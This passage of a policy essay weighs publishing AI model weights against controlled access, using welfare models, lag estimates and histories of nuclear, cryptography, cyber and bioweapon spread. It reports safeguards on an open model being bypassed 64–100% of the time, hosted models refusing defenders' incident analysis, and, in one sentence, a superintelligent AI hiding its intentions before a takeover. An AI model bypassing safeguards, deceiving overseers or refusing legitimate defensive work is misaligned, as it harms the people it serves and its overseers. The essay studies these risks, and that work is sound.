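If θ is 0.6, this threshold is 0.53 a year, so publication is better if attackers need less than about 1.9 years on average. If θ is 0.8, publication is better only if they need less than nine months on average. If θ is 1 or more, control is better however fast attackers are. θ can be that large because control also prevents opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses.

In the full model, harm grows faster than the capability gap between attackers and defenders. At the baseline, giving selected defenders a head start of 1.72 years and then publishing with safeguards has the highest welfare score, −1.07. Immediate publication with safeguards scores −1.11, control −1.46, and publication with minimal restrictions −1.96. Safeguards help even though experts can remove them, because Commey assumes that safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse.

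Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate publication with safeguards was best in 44% of them, a head start in 31%, control in 18%, and minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not the odds that each policy is right. Control was best in 32% of combinations with wider ranges and in 8% with narrower ones. It was best in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, and in 38% in the highest quarter. Publication with safeguards did better when each additional defender contributed more to everyone's protection.

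Most importantly for catastrophic risk, the model takes the cost of a catastrophe as an input. Commey assigns safeguarded publication a one-time expected cost of 0.38 for harm that persists because nobody can recall the weights. Doubling this to 0.76 would lower the score for immediate publication to about −1.49, below the score for control. Raising it to a little over three times its original value would make control the best of the four policies.

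Estimates of expected catastrophic loss can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. With a tail index of 0.7, raising the assumed limit on a single loss from $1 trillion to $10 trillion doubled the mean. Someone who accepts all of Commey's other figures could therefore choose either policy, depending on the limit they assume, which hardly any evidence can settle. The model is most useful for dangers with a known and moderate worst case.

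### Attack and defence with the same tool

Even if attackers and defenders get a model on the same day, one side may gain more from it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled invasions and cyberattacks. In their models, growing investment by both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later.

When AI tools improve equally for attackers and defenders, a program can become less safe before it becomes safer. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability p, independently. Attackers can use the flaws that they find and defenders miss, which number 100p(1 − p) on average. That is 9 flaws with weak tools (p = 0.1), 25 with better tools (p = 0.5), and 9 again with excellent tools (p = 0.9).

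But attackers may need only one flaw. The chance that they have at least one is still above 99.9% when p is 0.9, but falls to 63% when p is 0.99 and to about 10% when p is 0.999. Defenders who rely on finding flaws must find nearly all of them, and users must then install the repairs, which can be a weakest-link task.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) studied whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. The answer depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and on whether defenders can absorb it and deploy a solution. Software defenders have an unusually good record of deploying solutions because software makers can release a fix within days. Biology has no equivalent, so evidence that open models help software defenders doesn't show that they would help against a pandemic.

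The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-known case of defenders needing an open model. Commey recounts that staff first asked hosted frontier models to analyse the intrusion, but the models refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They ran it on their own computers, which also kept sensitive records in house. Commey notes that a host could instead offer verified responders an emergency mode, or a vetted organisation could run a model privately without its weights becoming public.

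Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew the broader lesson that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A critic, Papadatos, called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The break-in supports Delangue's point about the value of access, but Hugging Face is an AI company with expert staff, so it is weak evidence of how quickly a hospital could do the same.

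### How far open models trail

The time defenders have depends largely on how far open models trail closed ones. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of that gap in hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. In simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 matched the older Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

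AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it had only a few of them. They also had no active defenders, unlike many real networks. The open models were cheaper. At advertised prices, a long run in a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a less capable open model.

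The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar estimate in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which puts the model level with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, a lag of four months, and with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six. But a lag of a few months can mean a large gap in ability. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only two months before GLM-5.2 came out, scored 57%.

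A later estimate looks worse for open models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) measured GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. It scored 160 on their index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to a summary by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

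The two cyber estimates are closer than they seem, because AISI counted back from an open model's release, while Lee and Barry counted back from October. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August, when the lag was four to five months. Each new open model shortens the lag, which then grows day by day until the next one is released.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) shows this for general ability. The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind by 3 December.

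| Source | Ability | Open model | Lag at release | Lag when measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | – |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | – |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | – |
| Lee and Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | about 4 to 5 months | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months | 3 months |

It isn't clear that the general lag is shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Raschka's figures for other flagship models, measured at release, range from 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024 to 175 days for Amazon's Ergo in December 2026. All these comparisons cover models that the public could use or outsiders could test. Companies may have had stronger models privately before then, which would have given them longer to prepare.

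None of these figures is one of Commey's rates, because a lag is only the time until an equal open model exists, while λ also covers theft, foreign services and the time a group needs to make a model useful. Commey's model also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, but a new open model reaches both on the same day, so the outcome depends on who can use it first. When Commey added the delay before each side can use a model to the baseline, immediate publication with safeguards beat a head start only if defenders turned the model into working protection sooner than attackers turned it into working attacks.

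### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. In the meantime it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after publication. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

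In a staged release, a developer widens access step by step and can still change its plans until it publishes the weights. OpenAI took 264 days to publish the largest version of GPT-2 after announcing it in 2019. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 on its own servers for eleven days before publishing the weights. Hardware requirements can delay wider access further. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run K3, and few small organisations have those.

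Commey's formula for a head start shows how much two weeks can achieve. If selected defenders deploy protection at a rate μ, the chance that one of them finishes before attackers find a substitute and before publication at time τ is

μ/(μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the attackers' rate. The table uses Commey's 0.95 for λ, and compares a defender who needs about five months on average (Commey's baseline) with one who needs two years.

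| Length of head start | Defender needing five months | Defender needing two years |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 9% | 2% |
| Four months | 50% | 13% |
| Seven months | 63% | 20% |
| Unlimited | 72% | 34% |

Two weeks is enough to test a model and repair a few urgent flaws, but not to protect most organisations. The middle rows show roughly the head start that defenders get when a closed developer shares a model with them early and an equally capable open model appears four to seven months later. Even an unlimited head start usually fails to protect a slow organisation, because attackers tend to find another route first. Speeding up deployment would help such an organisation more than lengthening the restriction.

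Anthropic had tried to give defenders a longer head start with Mythos Preview. From April it gave the model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic that similarly capable models had now arrived. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious attackers could do, though it could also help defenders.

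Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but some evidence from other sources supports the same conclusion. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex simulated attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model. GLM-5.3 still trailed the best closed models. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that, by Z.ai's own figures, it scored 54% on ExploitBench, compared with 78% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

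Publishing a repair can help attackers by revealing where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, showed that GLM-5.3 could turn repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Software makers who publish repairs before shipping them used to rely on such work being slow and expensive. They may now have to shorten the delay or keep repairs private until the update is ready, which is harder for projects that develop their code in public.

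### Withholding a discovery

A developer can also withhold a dangerous discovery made with AI. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public.

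*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. In Commey's terms, she expects other people's λ to be high. Research can continue while its findings are restricted, because researchers need to know about a weakness to design a replacement, but most of the public does not.

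Secrecy is more useful here than for a published model because the companies can still decide who learns what, and when. Its value depends on how they use the time it gives them. Replacing a widely used encryption method can take years, far longer than the usual lag between closed and open models. Some of the damage would also be permanent, because new encryption protects only later messages. An attacker who has recorded earlier ones can read them whenever a method of breaking the old encryption becomes available.

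### Small disasters first

People may not need to prepare in advance if small disasters prompt them to act before large ones become possible. Scott Alexander makes this case in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, arguing that the public hates preparing for a threat but readily reacts, and often overreacts, after the first disaster. His examples are the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID-19 and the break-in at Hugging Face. On this argument, campaigners should use their limited influence to push for early action only when waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

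Alexander thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI could come without smaller disasters as a warning, because a clever system would hide its intentions until it was ready. He expects misuse of open weights to give more warning. Criminals would cause some billions of dollars of damage by hacking, and governments would respond long before the internet collapsed. He also thinks AI will make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. The first sign might be an attack by mail that kills two people instead of one, and he expects governments to panic and ban everything then.

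Alexander acknowledges the main weakness in his argument, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attempted attacks between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. He thinks it more likely that AI will make attempts both more frequent and deadlier, and that hacking alone will get people's attention.

How serious this weakness is depends on how quickly attacks become more effective and how often people attempt them. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. The Decoder reported an estimate by Lyptus Research that the length of hacking task AI can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If the effectiveness of biological attacks doubled every six months, which nobody has measured, the nine doublings would take 4.5 years. With one attempt a year on average, the chance of no attempt in that period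 is e^(−4.5), or about 1%. With one attempt a decade, it is 64%. If doublings took two months, even one attempt a year would leave a 22% chance of no warning. Alexander's argument therefore depends on his expectation that attempts will become more frequent.

### How large the next record will be

An attempt also has to be small enough to serve as a warning. If losses follow a Pareto law with tail index α, and the worst loss so far is m, the chance that a loss that breaks the record is at least r times as large is

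P(X > rm | X > m) = (θ/(rm))^α / (θ/m)^α = r^(−α)

The chance of a tenfold jump is the same whether the worst attack so far killed ten people or ten thousand, because the old record cancels out of the calculation.

| Size of the new record | α = 0.7 | α = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 times the old one | 62% | 38% |
| At least 10 times | 20% | 4% |
| At least 100 times | 4% | 0.2% |
| At least 1,000 times | 0.8% | 0.006% |

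Alexander is right about the usual case. Half of all new records are less than 2.7 times the old one when α is 0.7, and less than 1.6 times when it is 1.4. A jump from one death to a thousand would be very unlikely at either value. But when α is 0.7, which is close to the estimates for cyber losses and pandemics, one new record in five is at least ten times the old one, and that is common enough to worry about.

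The 2001 attack on New York killed nearly six times as many people as any other attack in the database that Clauset and Woodard used. Terrorism has a tail index of about 1.4, so about 8% of new records should be at least six times the old one. A jump of that size was therefore unusual but not extraordinary. Earlier attacks had given some warning, but none had been close to that size.

AI could change these odds only by changing α. If it lowered α from 1.4 to 1.2, the chance of a tenfold jump would rise from 4% to about 6%. If it instead doubled the harm from every attack, new records would come more often, but the chance of a tenfold jump would stay the same. That would support Alexander's argument, because more frequent records mean more warnings.

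Governments also need time to react. Suppose incidents large enough to count as a warning happen once a year on average, and a catastrophe is an incident at least ten times the size of the smallest warning. With α at 0.7, there is a 20% chance that the first incident is already a catastrophe. If it is not, and an effective response takes three years, there is a 45% chance of a catastrophe in the meantime. The overall chance that a catastrophe happens before the response is complete is 56%. A response within six months would reduce this to 28%. With α at 1.4, the overall chance is 15% with a three-year response and 6% with a six-month response. Warnings are therefore much more useful to a government that has prepared its response in advance, even if it lacks the political support to act before an incident.

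### The autumn of 2026 as a warning

The months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3 were an early test of these ideas. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisited his earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, he had seen little public evidence of change. "Black October", a wave of critical vulnerabilities that included the PHP flaws, then followed. Lambert largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and he doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and difficult change in how people maintain software.

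The wave did prompt action, as Alexander would expect. Companies put more people and money into repairs, and emergency responders were under strain. But Amazon still released Ergo's weights on 1 December. The incidents may have been too small to justify a ban, or people may have adapted to them. It's also hard to tell which incidents were warnings about open weights in particular, because running a downloaded model leaves no records with its developer. A government that wanted proof that an open model had caused a disaster might not get it for a long time.

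The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Waiting is less risky with a hosted model, because its owner can still tighten or withdraw access when the evidence arrives.

### Warnings after publication

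After an incident with an open model, a government can ban new releases, stop companies from hosting the old one and pay for better defences. These measures may help, but nobody can withdraw the existing copies the way the owner of a hosted model could withdraw access. AISI describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible.

Suppose, using invented figures, that developers publish two dangerous models a year, and each adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. After three years, a serious incident leads to a completely effective ban on new releases. The six existing models still carry a combined risk of 1.2% a year, or a 21% chance of catastrophe over the next twenty years. If the models had been hosted, their owners could have removed that risk by withdrawing them. If better defences cut the yearly risk by 20% each year, the chance of a catastrophe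 ever happening would be about 6%.

The same incident is more useful as a warning if a closed model causes it. An open model of equal ability will probably not exist for some months, so governments and developers have that long to decide whether anyone should publish one. If an open model causes the first incident, that model has already been published, and more capable open models may also be in circulation. Similarly, Alexander relies on closed models because he expects them to stay about six months ahead, which would give their developers time to warn others and prepare.

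Tests before release can reveal a danger before it causes a disaster. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers of open-weight models should state in advance which attackers they are testing for, including their skill, money, organisation and available time. A model that gives little help to a state laboratory might help a novice a great deal, so a test that doesn't specify the attacker can miss the danger.

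Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Testers of an open model would also have to anticipate later improvements, because users can retrain it or combine it with better tools years after its release.

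## What earlier dual-use technologies show

Pre-release tests can only estimate what people will do with a model. Older technologies with both peaceful and violent uses provide a different kind of evidence, because the consequences of their spread are already known. This section examines five cases: nuclear weapons, dynamite and the assault rifle, public cryptography, cyber tools stolen from a government, and chemical and biological weapons. For each case, it describes how many actors gained the capability, how fast they gained it, and what limited the harm that one of them could do. It also describes whether protection depended on total effort, the weakest link or the best shot, and what happened.

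### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, with about 12,187 warheads between them (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*).

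Kennedy's forecast was conditional, though it is often remembered as an exaggeration. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and described what might happen if the negotiations failed. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban in August 1963, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. PBS, in an account of Kennedy's speech on peace that year, credits these and later agreements with helping to hold the number of nuclear-armed states at nine. Because the warning prompted some of the action that prevented the outcome, the low number is not good evidence that the danger was small.

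Nuclear treaties worked partly because the materials for a bomb were scarce. Producing highly enriched uranium or plutonium takes large industrial plants that inspectors can visit and satellites can often detect. Knowledge alone was not enough to build a bomb. Libya bought equipment and weapon designs from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but still had no bomb when it gave up the effort in 2003. Other countries had the means but chose to stop. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Sweden ended its programme before building any.

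A single holder could do enormous harm, so safety depended on having few holders and on each acting with restraint. Protecting the materials from theft is a weakest-link task, but the number of links is manageable.

Political scientists disagree about whether the world would be safer if a few more states had nuclear weapons. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), Kenneth Waltz argued that it might be. He reasoned that leaders start conventional wars because they hope to win with acceptable losses, but that no gain is worth even a modest chance of losing several cities. He thought a small arsenal was enough to deter an attack, because the attacker couldn't be sure of destroying all of it. Waltz therefore expected new nuclear states to become more cautious, as the old ones had. He favoured a slow spread, which would give them time to adjust.

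Scott Sagan replied that military organisations, not perfectly rational states, control the weapons. Officers may favour a preventive war while a rival is still weak, or neglect to protect their own arsenal from a first strike. Complex systems also fail in ways nobody planned for. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan described an incident during the Cuban missile crisis in which a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, climbing the fence. This set off an alarm at a base in Wisconsin, which was wired wrongly and sent pilots running to their nuclear-armed aircraft. An officer stopped them on the runway.

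Sagan and Waltz drew opposite lessons from the 1999 war between India and Pakistan in the Kargil district of Kashmir, which began a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons. Sagan could point out that nuclear weapons had not prevented the war, and Waltz could point out that the war had stayed small.

The record since 1945 cannot settle the argument. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, but if the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, there would still have been a 44% chance of avoiding one for that long. The number of possible conflicts between pairs of nuclear states also grows faster than the number of nuclear states. Four states make 6 pairs, nine make 36, and 25 would make 300, though most pairs have no reason to fight.

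Even if Waltz is right about states, his argument depends on conditions that do not carry over to a published AI model. Deterrence requires that the victim can identify the attacker and that the attacker has something to lose. Both conditions hold for a government with a capital city, but neither may hold for an anonymous person who has downloaded a model. Sagan's argument carries over more easily, because each additional holder is another organisation that can make a mistake, whatever its intentions.

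### Dynamite and the assault rifle

Dynamite spread much further. In *Power to the People* (2019), the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin contrasts "closed" technologies, to which governments restrict access, with "open" ones that people can buy, adapt and sell. Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for mining and construction, and tried to control it through patents and his own factories. But competitors soon produced as many as 125 varieties, according to Boyd Brown's review of the book in *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021). Governments hesitated to regulate an explosive that railways and mines depended on, even after accidents and attacks.

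Anarchists and revolutionaries in several countries used dynamite in bombings for decades. But the damage from a bomb depends on how much explosive the bomber can obtain, move and hide. One of the deadliest attacks of the period, on Wall Street in 1920, killed 38 people. The 2001 attack on New York killed about 72 times as many. Dynamite therefore came close to meeting the smallness premise, and societies could respond as attacks occurred. The British Parliament, for example, rushed through the Explosive Substances Act in April 1883, during a bombing campaign by Irish republicans.

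The Soviet army adopted the Kalashnikov assault rifle in the late 1940s and kept it secret, not even supplying it to its North Korean allies during the Korean War. After Stalin's death, the Soviet government used the rifle to win allies and earn money. Within a few years, factories in China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany were making it and Yugoslavia had copied it without permission, so no government controlled it any longer.

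A lone gunman with a rifle can kill dozens of people. Anders Behring Breivik's attack on the Norwegian island of Utøya in 2011, one of the worst, killed 69. Cronin, in her reply to Law and colleagues, repeats a journalist's figure that Kalashnikovs kill a quarter of a million people a year. That is probably too high. *Global Mortality From Firearms* (2018), a study in JAMA, estimated that firearms of every make killed 251,000 people in 2016, outside war and police shootings, and more than a quarter of those deaths were suicides. But even a fraction of the journalist's figure would exceed the toll of most disasters. A technology can therefore meet the smallness premise and still do great harm when many small harms are added together.

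The Kalashnikov may also have helped rebels win wars. Cronin cites data showing that rebels won 34.9% of their conflicts with governments between 1900 and 1949, and 55% after 1950. She warns that the rifle is only one possible reason for the increase. Colonial empires were collapsing in the later period, and the superpowers armed and paid many of the rebels. People who favour distributing power might count some of these victories as a benefit, depending on who the rebels were and how they governed.

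Deborah Avant, another reviewer, objects that Cronin pays too little attention to what governments do with new technology. She adds that the features that attract terrorists to a technology, such as low cost and ease of use, also make it useful to everyone else. A rule aimed at those features would therefore restrict other users as well as terrorists. Cronin answers that her book describes many abuses by states but is about violence from below.

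### Public cryptography

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious work on codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. American officials spent three years investigating Zimmermann for exporting munitions without a licence, then dropped the case. The government relaxed most of its export controls in 2000, and today almost everyone with a phone uses strong encryption.

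This spread helped defenders because each bit added to an encryption key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, but adds almost no work for the user. A machine that tests a trillion keys a second can try every 40-bit key, the length that American export rules long allowed, in about one second. For a 128-bit key it would need around ten billion billion years. When both sides get faster computers, the defender can stay ahead by choosing a slightly longer key. Few other technologies favour the defender so strongly. The advantage lasts only while nobody finds a way to break the encryption without trying every key, which is why the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic reported to the US government in 2026 attracted so much attention.

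Encryption followed the best-shot rule at the design stage, since everyone could adopt the best published method. Outside scrutiny helped identify that method. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls while keeping a spare key for the police. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the police-access feature. Adopting good encryption was easier than installing a software fix across a hospital network, because two people who have it can protect their messages even if their neighbours don't.

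In 1997 Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, had warned the Senate that widespread encryption without a spare key for the authorities would devastate their ability to fight crime and prevent terrorism. Nothing so drastic followed. The rate of violent crime in the United States fell by roughly 40% between 1997 and 2014, though encryption had little to do with the fall. Court records are a more direct test. In 2013, American judges authorised more than 3,500 wiretaps, and state police reported only nine that year in which encryption stopped them reading the messages.

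Later records give the warning more support. In 2019 investigators could not get past the encryption in more than 400 of some 3,200 wiretaps, because messaging apps had begun to encrypt everything automatically. Criminals also used strong encryption in ransomware attacks, locking victims' files and demanding payment for the key. So Freeh was right that encryption would obstruct investigators, but wrong about how much this would damage public safety, at least over the first two decades.

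The restrictions also did harm, some of which appeared only much later. Software makers built in deliberately weak encryption to satisfy the export rules, and much of it remained after the rules were gone. In 2015 Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues showed in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that attackers could force connections to use this weak encryption on 8.4% of the secure servers among the million most popular websites. A US National Research Council panel concluded in 1996 that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and the record so far supports that judgement.

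### Cyber tools stolen from a government

On 14 April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had obtained from the US National Security Agency. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

The first large attack, WannaCry, came on 12 May, 28 days after the leak and 59 days after the fix. It spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded a ransom from their owners. Britain's National Audit Office found that it disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 hospital and other health trusts, and estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were cancelled. The attack did not specifically target the health service. A security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped most of the spread within hours by registering a web address that the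 program checked before it ran. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. The same governments attributed it to Russian military intelligence, which had aimed it at Ukraine. It reached companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and even some in Russia. The usual damage estimate of $10 billion is an unaudited White House figure that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired in 2018. American prosecutors counted nearly $1 billion in losses at just three victims, which makes a total in the billions credible.

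These attacks followed the weakest-link rule inside each network. NotPetya could enter through one computer without the fix and then use stolen passwords to reach others that had it, so an organisation that had updated 99% of its machines could still lose nearly all of them. Between organisations, protection was closer to total effort, because each organisation that installed the fix everywhere removed one place the programs could spread from.

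Of the five cases, this one most resembles the publication of a model's weights. The tools could be copied for free, and nobody could recall the copies. Keeping the tools secret had not guaranteed exclusive use. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a group it linked to China had used versions of some of them at least a year before the leak. The two worst attacks came from governments that already had skilled hackers. The leak saved them time and gave them a better tool, but it is unclear what they would have done without it.

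Open models look more dangerous than the leaked tools in one respect. EternalBlue attacked a single flaw, and each computer that received the fix became immune to it. A capable model can look for new flaws, so no single fix makes it harmless. But defenders can also use a model to find and repair flaws, whereas the leaked tools were of little use for anything but attack.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Very few non-state groups are known to have made chemical or biological weapons. The best-documented attempt was by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that his followers should hasten the end of the world. A team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult and published its findings in *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011).

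According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan by 1995, and millions of dollars for its weapons programmes. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral research in virology. Over several years the cult repeatedly tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo. As far as anyone knows, these attacks harmed no one, not even the members who accidentally exposed themselves. The cult's leader, Asahara, eventually concluded that the Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

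The chemical programme was more successful. Attacks with the nerve agent sarin in 1994 and 1995 killed 20 people, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, counts more than 5,500 injured in the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. Danzig said a trained person can make chemical weapons by following a recipe, while growing bacteria requires a hands-on feel for the work. Such tacit knowledge, which is gained through practice and hard to write down, was one of the main things the cult lacked.

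Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found the same obstacle in government programmes. Her *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) compares the efforts of the Soviet Union, the United States, Iraq, South Africa and Aum. Documents, equipment and money were not enough to transfer a capability. One Soviet plant took years to reproduce other plants' results, even though it had received written procedures and experienced staff from them. Secrecy slowed learning further, because people who could not talk freely could not easily learn from each other. On this account, a group is limited by its ability to organise skilled people over a long period, and better access to documents would not remove that limit.

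The American anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and made 17 others ill, also suggest that skill is important. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an experienced researcher at an army laboratory, but he died before any trial and a scientific panel found the laboratory evidence inconclusive. If the FBI was right, one skilled insider with ordinary resources carried out a deadly anthrax attack, which a rich organisation of thousands had been unable to do.

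Aum's failure also had causes that another group might avoid. Bleek thinks bungling contributed as much as the difficulty of the task, though so much went wrong that fixing any one problem would probably not have produced a successful attack. The Japanese police were remarkably slow to act, but even their occasional interventions disrupted the programmes, which the cult shelved several times for fear of a raid. The cult kept trying after every failure, and hardly anyone recognised the failed attacks as warnings before the sarin attacks.

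### Does AI lower the barrier?

The largest test of whether AI can replace tacit knowledge took place in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best language models of the time, which ran without the usual filters for dangerous biology. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that modelled producing a virus, using a harmless substitute.

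Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. People in the AI group also tended to get further before failing. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which would make sense if the missing knowledge was easier to show than to describe.

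The result is only partly reassuring. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but there were only nine successes in total. They calculate that, with so few, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the sequence. The trial also tested novices with models that are now more than a year old. But it left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder.

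The effect is much larger for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also answered. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best answers the models could give. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

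The simplest way to reconcile the two studies is that AI supplies knowledge but not manual skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, reaches roughly this conclusion. Later work suggests that manual skill was only part of the problem. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations from the 2025 trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026). Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice on the same work. If the models' errors held the novices back, that part of the barrier is already shrinking.

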